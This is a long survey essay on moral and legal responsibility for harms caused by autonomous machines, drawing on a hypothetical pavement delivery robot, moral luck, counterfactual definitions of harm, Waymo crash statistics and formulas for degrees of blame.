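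Legal writers disagree about how much a developer can foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a risk that its own system's logs identified, and should count as knowing about the risks that the training data reflects. The argument from logs works well when the robot estimated a danger and recorded it, but less well when its model is incomplete, because the log of the accident would contain only a dog and a bag. The training data might be more incriminating, because the developer would already have had evidence of the risk if the data included footage of seated people whom someone had labelled as clutter.

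The premise about control has a similar weakness, because the control condition requires only that a person could have influenced what happened. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents and points out that their users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. Employers also lack complete control over a new driver, but they can still be to blame for letting the driver take a vehicle without checking for a licence.

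Fraser and Suzor, whom *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also cites, give a better version of the objection. They hold that the responsible party must have knowledge and control at the same time. When the robot turned, the supervisor had a stop button but did not know about the gap, and the developer, who was in a position to know about it, had no button. But earlier control can be enough, as it was for the driver with epilepsy. The developer's engineers could have found and closed the gap during testing.

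### Blame for not knowing

Suppose the engineers had no idea that the robot could not recognise seated people. Their ignorance is a weaker excuse if it is their own fault, as it was for John, who pressed the button without reading the warning sign. To blame them, we have to identify an earlier failure to find out. Perhaps one of them approved a test plan in which every dummy was standing.

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen raise a difficulty about this. The engineer who approved the plan is to blame for the resulting ignorance only if she was to blame for approving it. If she thought the plan was adequate, she acted from ignorance again, and someone has to show that she was to blame for that ignorance too. Perhaps she had skipped a training course on test design, but if she thought the course was about something else, the same question arises again. The chain can end only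 at a wrongful act that somebody knew was wrong at the time, so all responsibility for wrongdoing must trace back to such an act, as *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) summarizes Zimmerman's view. Rosen concludes that, because such acts are hard to identify, we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

This would excuse many people. The Uber staff who cut the number of people in each test car from two to one knew that they were removing a safeguard, but they may well have believed that the new arrangement was acceptable. If so, they knew about the risk without knowing that it was wrong to take it.

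George Sher, whose view Goetze also describes, denies that blame must trace back to a knowing wrong. He thinks people can be responsible for what they fail to notice if the failure comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. An engineer who never thinks about people unlike herself would be to blame for overlooking them, although she never decided to. But some people are forgetful by nature, and it is not obvious that forgetting something is worse when it is in character.

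Whichever view is right, the problem also arises where no machine is involved. The regress argument also excuses a surgeon who sincerely forgot to count the swabs, so anyone who accepts it should find responsibility gaps in hospitals and building sites too. If the surgeon is to blame because counting was easy and the reason for it was obvious, then an engineer who never tested the robot on a seated person can be blamed on the same grounds.

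### Who took the risk

Another way to answer Matthias is to accept that nobody foresaw the harmful act and blame whoever took the risk of it. Sebastian Köhler's *Responsible AI?* (2020) distinguishes agents that choose their own goals from those that choose only the means to goals that others set. If Smith hires Jones to service his car and Jones does not do it, Jones is to blame, because Jones is an agent of the first kind. But if Jackson orders a dog to destroy a neighbour's furniture, Jackson is to blame, although the dog decides how to tear up the sofa. A delivery robot resembles the dog, because the company tells it to deliver a parcel and it works out how.

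Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Commanders do not fully control child soldiers, who are too young to bear responsibility, so nobody seems responsible when they kill civilians. Köhler, by contrast, mentions children, along with animals and tools, as things that adults use for their own purposes and remain responsible for. Köhler's view is more plausible here, because a warlord who arms ten-year-olds is surely no less to blame for the people they shoot if he did not choose the targets.

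The dog example doesn't fully match the robot case, though, because Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed, whereas nobody wanted the robot to injure anyone. If Jackson had sent the dog to fetch a newspaper and it had bitten the postman, most people would want to know whether it had bitten anyone before. So Köhler's reply shows that the robot's choice of route does not in itself excuse the company, but whether the company is to blame still depends on what it knew or should have known. A deployer knows that robots sometimes hurt people, but it may have had no reason to suspect that the developer had not accounted for people who sit down.

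Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also denies that such machines act on their own. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) develops the idea for AI agents. On this view, a system often acts jointly with a group of humans, which can include developers as well as users. This makes it harder for the humans to disown the result, but it does not show which of them was at fault.

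Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the debate has focused on the wrong problem. If a machine's risk is acceptably low, they argue, the harm it does can be blameless without leaving a gap in responsibility. If the risk is too high, the people who designed, made or approved the machine are indirectly to blame. They therefore think we should worry about a "control gap", which exists when a machine does not control its own behaviour well enough to keep the risk acceptable. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp goes further, calling the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing to replace it with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

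An advantage of focusing on risk is that engineers can address it before anyone gets hurt. But somebody has to measure the risk, and if the tests have the same gaps as the model, a company could sincerely conclude that a dangerous robot was safe.

#### Delegation

Porter's *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021) deals with cases in which the people involved had been careful. In one, robots in a care home help residents stand up, adjusting their pressure and speed to each person's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull so hard that it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

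Porter first traces responsibility back to the people who delegated the task to the machine, even though they no longer had control or knowledge when it acted. They include those on the spot who decided to use it and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. The harm is attributable to them, meaning it is a proper basis for judging them morally. The second question is whether they are also to blame, which depends on how they made the decision to delegate. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they considered only the probability and severity of harm and left out other moral values, or if the machine's purpose did not justify exposing people to the risk.

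The care home would probably pass, since the robots spare the staff exhausting work and help people who cannot stand up alone. The delivery robot is more doubtful. On Porter's account, its developer and deployer might be to blame for an unforeseen injury if the robot was delivering doughnuts, but not if it was delivering insulin, even if they were equally careful in both cases. Some people will find that too harsh on the doughnut company, but most people already accept that an ambulance may take risks that a pizza van may not, and Porter extends that judgement to risks whose details nobody could predict.

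A critic could also object that Porter drops the control and knowledge conditions just where they cause trouble, since she treats delegation as an exception to them. The exception is easiest to defend when the person delegating knew the machine would have to make choices they could not predict, which is usually why they wanted an autonomous machine.

### Answering without blame

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four gaps, which concern culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. People can therefore still have duties when nobody is to blame for a harm.

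Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame and asks what people should do about the harm. If a small child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", meaning that the child's behaviour owes so much to the parents that it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are in a similar position because they choose the training data, decide what to reward, and judge when the training is finished. If the system hurts someone, they should apologise, offer compensation where possible, explain what happened and change the system.

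Goetze thinks these reasons are stronger when the connection to the machine is more central to a person's identity. Oddly, this implies that an engineer who is devoted to her work would have a stronger duty to make amends than a colleague who sees it as a way to pay the rent, even though they wrote the same code. Goetze also emphasizes their shared professional role, which seems a better basis for the duty.

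Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), claims there is too much responsibility rather than too little. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. They need not have been at fault or, as is usually required, able to foresee the harm. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would treat the parents with contempt if he said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

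In Kiener's main example, an engineer, Carol, writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short break in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan must both answer for it. In a real accident, the testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators might have to answer as well. Kiener admits that it is impractical to call on all of them to answer and arbitrary to pick out a few.

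One objection is that Matthias was asking about blame, and having dozens of blameless people explain themselves does not make any of them blameworthy. Kiener replies that if a fair system for giving answers existed, it is unclear why anyone would still need blame, except where the answers revealed a fault. That may satisfy someone who wants to know why their leg is broken, but it will not satisfy people who want somebody to suffer for it. Danaher's evidence suggests that many people want this.

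One way to avoid picking someone arbitrarily is to ask for a volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Kiener defends a similar power to take responsibility by declaration, and he raises the main objection himself, that nobody can create responsibility simply by announcing it. A general who signs such a promise may acquire a duty to resign or apologise, but signing does not make the general guilty of what the robot later does.

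#### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that we need not regard them as a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that bothers nobody is like a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words, since if a responsibility gap is by definition a harm that calls for someone to blame, it is also bad by definition. Without using the term, we can still ask Königs's question of what we lose if an accident was nobody's fault.

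Goetze says that blaming wrongdoers relieves anger, provides retribution, shows them that they behaved badly, and pushes them to do better. If nobody behaved badly, nobody needs to be shown that they did. Improvements can happen without blame, as they do when accident investigators look for causes rather than culprits. A more serious worry is that a company may stop looking for hazards if it expects to escape blame by saying that nobody could have foreseen them. But a company that stops looking for this reason is to blame for its ignorance, even on Zimmerman's demanding view, provided it knows it is doing wrong.

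Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of this debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially over how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. That seems right, since someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment will see a responsibility gap where Kiener sees many people who owe an explanation.

### Could the machine be responsible?

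If the third premise were false, the robot itself could be held responsible, and there would be no gap. Sparrow argues that we could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, he adds, there would be little point in sending them to war in place of soldiers, since their deaths would matter as much.

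Thomas Hellström suggests that a system trained with rewards and penalties might respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze answers that this is closer to retraining a badly brought up dog than to holding somebody responsible. Porter argues that a future machine could learn to act out of genuine regard for others and would then bear a small share of responsibility. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects even a small share, arguing that systems based on optimization cannot respond to norms at all and that the supposed gap is a "mirage" that comes from treating them as partial agents. It concludes that all the responsibility falls on the designers, deployers and operators. But showing that the machine is not responsible does not by itself show that any of these people did something wrong.

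Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that something should be allowed to act freely only if it can bear responsibility, which means recognising the rights of others and being open to blame or punishment for violating them. Autonomous machines fail this test, but so do guide dogs, which few people want to ban.

#### Companies and electronic persons

The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with companies because both can pursue goals and change the world without being human. Many people already hold companies responsible for what they do, and List tentatively argues that AI systems could also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. The comparison shows that a responsible agent need not have a human body. But a company contains people who can understand an accusation, argue about it and change the company's policy, and a delivery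 robot does not. Danaher adds that the public is often dissatisfied even when a company pays. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to be punished, not just their banks.

A legal person does not have to be a moral agent, so legislators could give robots a legal status without deciding whether robots are moral agents. In May 2016, a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" with specific rights and obligations, including a duty to make good any damage they cause. The proposal did not become law.

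An electronic person could pay only if somebody gave it money or insurance. If the law also protected its owner from further claims, the owner would have a reason to give it as little as possible. Businesses have used companies in this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966, a taxi business consisted of ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued the owner of the companies, but the court held that the pedestrian's complaint was not enough to make the owner personally liable. A fleet of delivery robots, each of them a legal person with a small bank account, would give its owner the same advantage.

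*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a better case for legal personhood by considering AI agents with no identifiable owner. If such an agent keeps operating after the person who set it up has disappeared, there may be nobody else to sue. The delivery robot, by contrast, has a deployer with an office and a bank account.

### AI agents

Recent work on AI agents mostly revives Matthias's argument with new reasons for the second premise. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an agent's behaviour can depend on a developer's standing instructions, a user's request, text the AI model generates, tool results, and messages from other agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that an agent's decision may have no traceable causal connection to any particular human. Other papers treat the problem mathematically, including *Higher-Order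 Responsibility* (2025) and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which presents an impossibility theorem.

These papers make a good case that the person who caused a particular decision can be hard to find, but a weaker case that nobody is to blame. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* itself says that if people operated the agents under negligent policies, the blame could shift towards those policies. A company that gives a thousand agents access to its customers' bank accounts without a spending limit has made a traceable decision, even if nobody can reconstruct how the money disappeared. An article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from such decisions, including which permissions to give the system and where to deploy it.

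### Harms that remain blameless

The developer of the delivery robot cannot use the responsibility gap as an excuse, because it could easily have foreseen that people sit on pavements. Some other harms would still be nobody's fault. Suppose people start riding a new kind of electric board lying flat, and a robot hits a rider in the first week. The developer had tested the robot thoroughly, had programmed it to slow down near unfamiliar objects, and was watching for reports of new hazards. Blaming anyone for this accident would be unreasonable. Kiener would still expect the developer to answer for it, and Goetze would expect its engineers to help put things right. The developer could not use the same excuse for a second such accident six months later if it had done nothing since the first.

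An accident can also be blameless even when its general kind was foreseeable. A robot that carries medicine may injure someone once in ten million deliveries because of a combination of glare, rain and a worn wheel. If its makers looked for such combinations, kept the risk low and had a good enough reason to impose it, they are not to blame on either Porter's account or Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's.

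The hardest cases arise when many people each make a small mistake. An engineer might not reply to an email, a tester might round up a figure, and a manager might approve a report after reading only the summary. Danaher expects that in large teams, each member will bear too little blame to match the harm. Kiener, following Zimmerman, rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, which gives each person a smaller slice when more people share it. But even if each person is fully responsible for their own mistake, it is still small compared with the harm, which may include a death.

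## Should blame depend on how things turned out?

Suppose two companies, one in Leeds and one in York, run the same delivery robot. They tested it and trained their supervisors in the same way, and neither noticed that its model has no category for people who are sitting. In each city, a dog steps in front of a robot, and the robot swerves towards a wall. The Leeds robot breaks the leg of someone sitting there, while the York robot hits nobody. Many people would blame the Leeds company more, although the cases differ only in whether someone was sitting by the wall.

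Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the term, expecting it to sound like a contradiction, and he and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) presents it as a conflict between a principle and a practice. The principle is that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we should not judge two people differently if the only other differences between them were beyond their control. Yet we do this constantly. We blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose intended victim tripped just as the bullet arrived. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail, we blame the one who hits a child more than the one who finds the road empty.

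The principle is stricter than the control condition. Both robot companies meet the control condition, because each could have tested the robot on a seated person. The principle also requires that the amount of blame not depend on whether anyone was sitting by the wall, which neither company could control.

### Denying the luck or accepting it

Nagel doubted that anyone could apply the principle consistently. Luck affects circumstances as well as results. If the York company had worked in a city where nobody ever sits on the pavement, its oversight would have been harmless. Luck also affects character, since an engineer's carefulness depends partly on genes and upbringing. Everything she does also has causes that go back before her birth. Nagel thought that if we set all of this aside, nothing is left to judge, and he concluded that in a sense the problem has no solution.

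People who defend the principle against luck in results usually try to explain why we are tempted to break it. We rarely know how careful somebody was, so we treat the result as evidence. A person who hears only about the injury in Leeds may suspect that the company cut corners. Experiments by Kneer and Machery support this explanation, because people who compare both outcomes tend to judge them equally. An investigator who read the two companies' test records would find no difference between them. In practice, though, investigators will probably read only the records in Leeds, where the injury happened.

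Luck and fault are harder to separate in real cases. In 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that this crash and the one in Tempe were enough to shut down both companies' driverless programmes. Cruise was unlucky that another vehicle hit the pedestrian first, but it was at fault for then failing to report the crash fully to the regulator.

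Zimmerman, whose regress argument would excuse many careless engineers, also denies that luck affects how much blame a person deserves. He separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, the Leeds company is responsible for more things than the York company, including a broken leg, but the two are equally to blame.

On another view, blame is equal but what people should do afterwards depends on the result. Williams observed that the blameless lorry driver in his example will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and may want to make amends. Susan Wolf thinks there is a nameless virtue in taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires. Henning Jensen adds a practical reason for treating the lucky and the unlucky differently. Everyone takes some risks, and if we blamed people fully for each of them, no one could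 meet the standard of care.

Some philosophers find this unconvincing. Michael Moore argues that if people who cause more harm ought to blame themselves more, there is no good reason left to deny moral luck. Domsky objects that we not only want the unlucky driver to feel worse but also judge that driver to be more blameworthy. We do seem to judge this way, but that does not show that the judgement is correct. It seems fairer to say that the two robot companies are equally to blame for never testing the robot on a seated person, and that only the Leeds company has someone to apologise to and compensate.

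The two companies are equally blameworthy at first, but if the York company hears of the injury and keeps its robots running unchanged, it becomes more blameworthy than the Leeds company was on the day of the accident.

### Where the law follows outcomes

A person can recover damages for negligence only if they suffered damage. The York company was just as careless, but nobody there has a claim against it. This is easy to justify if damages are meant to compensate for a loss, because there was no loss in York.

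Letting outcomes affect blame is harder to justify in criminal law. American courts generally punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Hart asked why a criminal who is equally dangerous and wicked should be punished less because the intended harm happened not to occur. For at least some offences, the Model Penal Code prescribes the same punishment whether or not the attempt succeeds. Defenders of the difference often give reasons unrelated to blame, such as the need to balance deterrence against privacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we may then mistake this legal difference for a moral one.

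In negligence law, a court judges the defendant's care by what was foreseeable at the time, but it hears the case only because harm resulted.

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission that Germany's transport minister set up, contains 20 rules for automated vehicles. Under these rules, the state should license and monitor driving systems, and a licence is justifiable only if the system is expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. The rules permit some unavoidable risk. Because licensing takes place before anyone is hurt, a regulator who applied this test would treat the robots in Leeds and York identically.

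Regulators can also learn from accidents that did little damage. The US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and at first they had to report any physical contact. In June 2025 it raised the threshold to roughly the level at which people report crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues approve because the reports are now easier to compare with crashes of human-driven vehicles. But the regulator will receive fewer reports of collisions that were minor only by luck.

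### Harm compared with what?

The robot harmed the person in Leeds in the sense that they would have been better off if it had not swerved. This is the most widely accepted account of harm: an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula that an algorithm can use. They compare the person's actual well-being with what it would have been under a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment:

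Harm = max(0, well-being under the default action − actual well-being)

Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the algorithm has to estimate it from a model of causes and effects and average over the possibilities.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent.

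| | Survive | Survive only because of the treatment | Die only because of the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

A system that counted only survivors would rate the treatments equally, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer Treatment 1. Half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. The formula can reproduce the doctors' preference by subtracting an extra penalty for harm from each option's score. In a model of aripiprazole doses, a slightly lower dose cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

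This would not have helped the delivery robot, because a penalty for harm has no effect on an outcome that is missing from the model.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. A robot company could likewise argue that its robots always swerve around dogs, so swerving is the default and counts as zero harm.

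They therefore use a default level of well-being. An act harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative could have left them better off. The level depends on what people can reasonably expect. On this view, receiving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not one in a European country where nobody expects tips. Their definition also covers harms that would have happened anyway. If a cyclist would have run over the seated person a second later and broken the same leg, the simple comparison implies that the robot did no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by holding fixed that the cyclist never hit anyone.

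The numbers depend on how harm is defined. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, rather than 0 and 10 per cent. They compare all the options at once, so a patient who dies on Treatment 1 can count as harmed if Treatment 2 would have cured them. Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of the 20 per cent who die on Treatment 1, which gives the 16 per cent. These figures all measure harm, and calculating blame would also require facts about what the person choosing knew.

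#### A better system that harms a patient

Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to look for brain tumours in scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family says that a doctor would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy.

Invented figures show how both can be right. Suppose 1,000 patients have operable tumours, and doctors would find 900 of the tumours and the system 950. The system misses 30 that doctors would have found, but finds 80 that they would have missed. Switching to the system therefore gives 80 patients a chance of an operation and takes that chance from 30 others, a net gain of 50.

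The system harmed those 30 patients if the default is a doctor's diagnosis, but none of them if the default is the hospital's policy of using the system. Beckers and colleagues do not say which default is correct, and they see it as an advantage that their definition shows what the two sides disagree about. The family's default seems right for deciding whether the hospital owes them an explanation, because they are asking about one scan, while the hospital's seems right for deciding whether to keep the system. But if the hospital had enough doctors, it could have done better than either default by having a doctor check the scans that the system had cleared.

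The people harmed are also easier to identify than the people helped. The 30 families can ask a doctor to look at the old scan and discover what went wrong, but the 80 patients who gained have no reason to wonder whether a doctor would have missed their tumours.

### When every option hurts someone

In another of their examples, a driverless car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It will hit that car in eight seconds, but the manufacturer's standard allows a human ten seconds to take over. The driverless car steers into the safety fence and injures its owner, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured Bob much more seriously and injured the other driver too.

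The manufacturer can argue from necessity that causing a harm is permissible if it is the only way to prevent a worse one. Beckers and colleagues would say that the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because its only alternative was worse for him. But Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and avoided injury. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him, because alerting him was a better option and the manufacturer had excluded it.

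A necessity argument depends on whether the list of options was complete and on how the emergency arose. The delivery robot could not stop before hitting the dog, but it could have if it had been moving more slowly. Under the Model Penal Code, people who negligently create an emergency cannot use necessity as a defence to a charge that requires only negligence.

The German commission wanted developers to prevent such dilemmas, for example by making vehicles drive defensively or by limiting where they operate. When a collision is unavoidable, its rules put people before animals and property. Under those rules, the robot in the pavement case clearly should have hit the dog, but its model lacked the fact it needed to apply them.

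The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving notes that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully under German law, but is not necessarily culpable. A court can excuse the driver after considering the particular circumstances. A programmer is not in an emergency and has months to think, and the commission doubts that anyone can program a court's verdicts in such cases in advance.

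The commission prohibits choosing victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and it forbids setting one victim off against another. It also says that programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. The last two rules seem to conflict, because a car that swerves towards one person to miss five is reducing the number of injuries. One way to reconcile them is to treat the decision as a general policy chosen before the journey, when nobody knows who will be among the five, so that it can lower the risk for everyone. The commission adds that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which most naturally means that a car may not drive onto the pavement to save its passengers.

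#### Distributing risk

An autonomous vehicle usually distributes risk rather than choosing a victim. A car that leaves more room when overtaking a cyclist puts its passengers slightly closer to oncoming traffic. Nearly every time, nobody is hurt, but over millions of journeys the distance it leaves affects how many of the injured are cyclists and how many are passengers. Developers can therefore ask how to share the risk fairly.

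Adding up expected injuries is not enough to judge a policy. Beckers and colleagues discuss work by Heidari and others that describes a policy by each person's probability of being harmed. Suppose one policy is certain to injure a particular person out of 100, and another gives each of the 100 a one per cent chance of injury. Both policies have one expected injury, but people tend to find it more troubling to single out a victim. Heidari and colleagues suggest adjusting each probability to reflect how people perceive it before adding them up. The adjustment can favour either policy. If people treat a one per cent chance as three per cent, the shared risk counts as three injuries, but if they ignore it, the shared risk counts as none. Beckers and colleagues say that both reactions occur, so the method may help explain which policies governments adopt, but it is a poor guide to which are fair.

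It also matters who is injured. Beckers and colleagues point out that we would feel differently about a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 if all of them came from one poor minority. A delivery robot that always swerves towards the wall puts nearly all the risk on people who sit on pavements, some of whom have nowhere else to go. The developer could make the robot slow down instead, so that its customers bear part of the burden by waiting longer.

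### What safety figures for a whole fleet can justify

The best evidence on whether autonomous vehicles reduce injuries overall comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Teoh and colleagues, whose work the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported, read the crash reports that companies had to file and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They compared these with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

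| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With an injury (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| With an injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| With a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two human injury rates differ so much partly because Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The reductions are still almost the same, though Waymo's would fall from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

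Newer cars are safer whoever drives them, but this explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven cars. Waymo's figures also show 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injure cyclists, so it does not seem to protect its passengers at the expense of people outside. The improvement varies by type of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues over 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's latest figures, injury crashes of that type are down by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48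 per cent.

The evidence has limits. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which can happen even in an empty car, fell by a similar amount. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only a 35 per cent reduction in police-reportable crashes, and in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. None of these results apply to other companies or to pavement robots. The institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

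The choice of baseline matters most for questions of blame. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, while negligence law uses the standard of a reasonable person, who is none of these. A fleet could easily beat the average and still make mistakes that a sober, attentive driver would not. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not in itself make a fleet "safe", and Waymo likewise says its comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

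#### Fewer injuries and the people who are injured

The argument for deployment is that it reduces harm. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same 271 million miles as its cars would have had 841 more crashes with injuries. In an earlier update, it estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than humans could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. The German commission even says that introducing automated driving may be ethically necessary if it would reduce harm.

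This is a good reason to let the cars on the road, and it defeats the objection that a company does wrong merely by running a fleet that will sometimes hurt people. But Waymo's rate still implies about 180 crashes with injuries. In early 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The child's parents could accept every figure in the table and still want to know why the car did not stop.

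Often somebody else will have caused the crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. A good average safety record does not explain what went wrong in those 10 or show that the company could not have prevented it. The company still has to explain them, just as a surgeon with the best survival rate in the country has to explain a swab left inside a patient.

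Preventing injuries elsewhere can excuse the company only if doing so required accepting the risk of this one. Suppose the robots in Leeds injure 80 per cent fewer people than bicycle couriers did, and that making them stop for every unfamiliar object would have slowed the service so much that the couriers came back. The company could then tell the person with the broken leg that it knew about this risk and accepted it for a good reason, though it would still owe them compensation. But the company did not know about the risk, and a test with one seated person would have taken an afternoon.

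## Can degrees of blame be calculated?

We can blame the company in Leeds for never testing its robot on a seated person, without saying how much blame it deserves. Since 2004, researchers have proposed formulas that calculate a degree of blame, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Some want to help accident investigators. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, also wants a definition that an AI system could use when it decides what to do.

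### Counting the changes

Most of these formulas start from a causal model, which uses variables and equations to describe how an event came about. Each variable stands for a fact that could have been different, and each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of others. A simple causal model of the pavement case has four yes-or-no variables: whether the robot swerves, whether someone is sitting by the wall, whether the supervisor presses stop, and whether anyone is injured. Its only equation sets the injury variable to yes if the robot swerves, someone is sitting there and the supervisor does not press stop.

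An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. If we set the stop button to "pressed" and leave the robot and the seated person as they were, the injury does not occur, so the supervisor's failure to press stop was a cause.

This test breaks down when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote still leaves a win by 10 to 1, so no vote seems to have caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also count a vote as a cause if it would have made the difference after some other changes. They then define a degree of responsibility:

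Degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

*k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act determines the outcome. At 11–0, *k* is five because five other people have to switch sides before one more switch changes the winner, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. At 6–5, *k* is zero for the six winning voters, so each has a degree of 1, while the five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that people allocate responsibility in roughly this way.

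These degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 in a 6–5 vote. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, calculate them from the records of groups of robots and AI agents, and warn readers not to treat them as shares.

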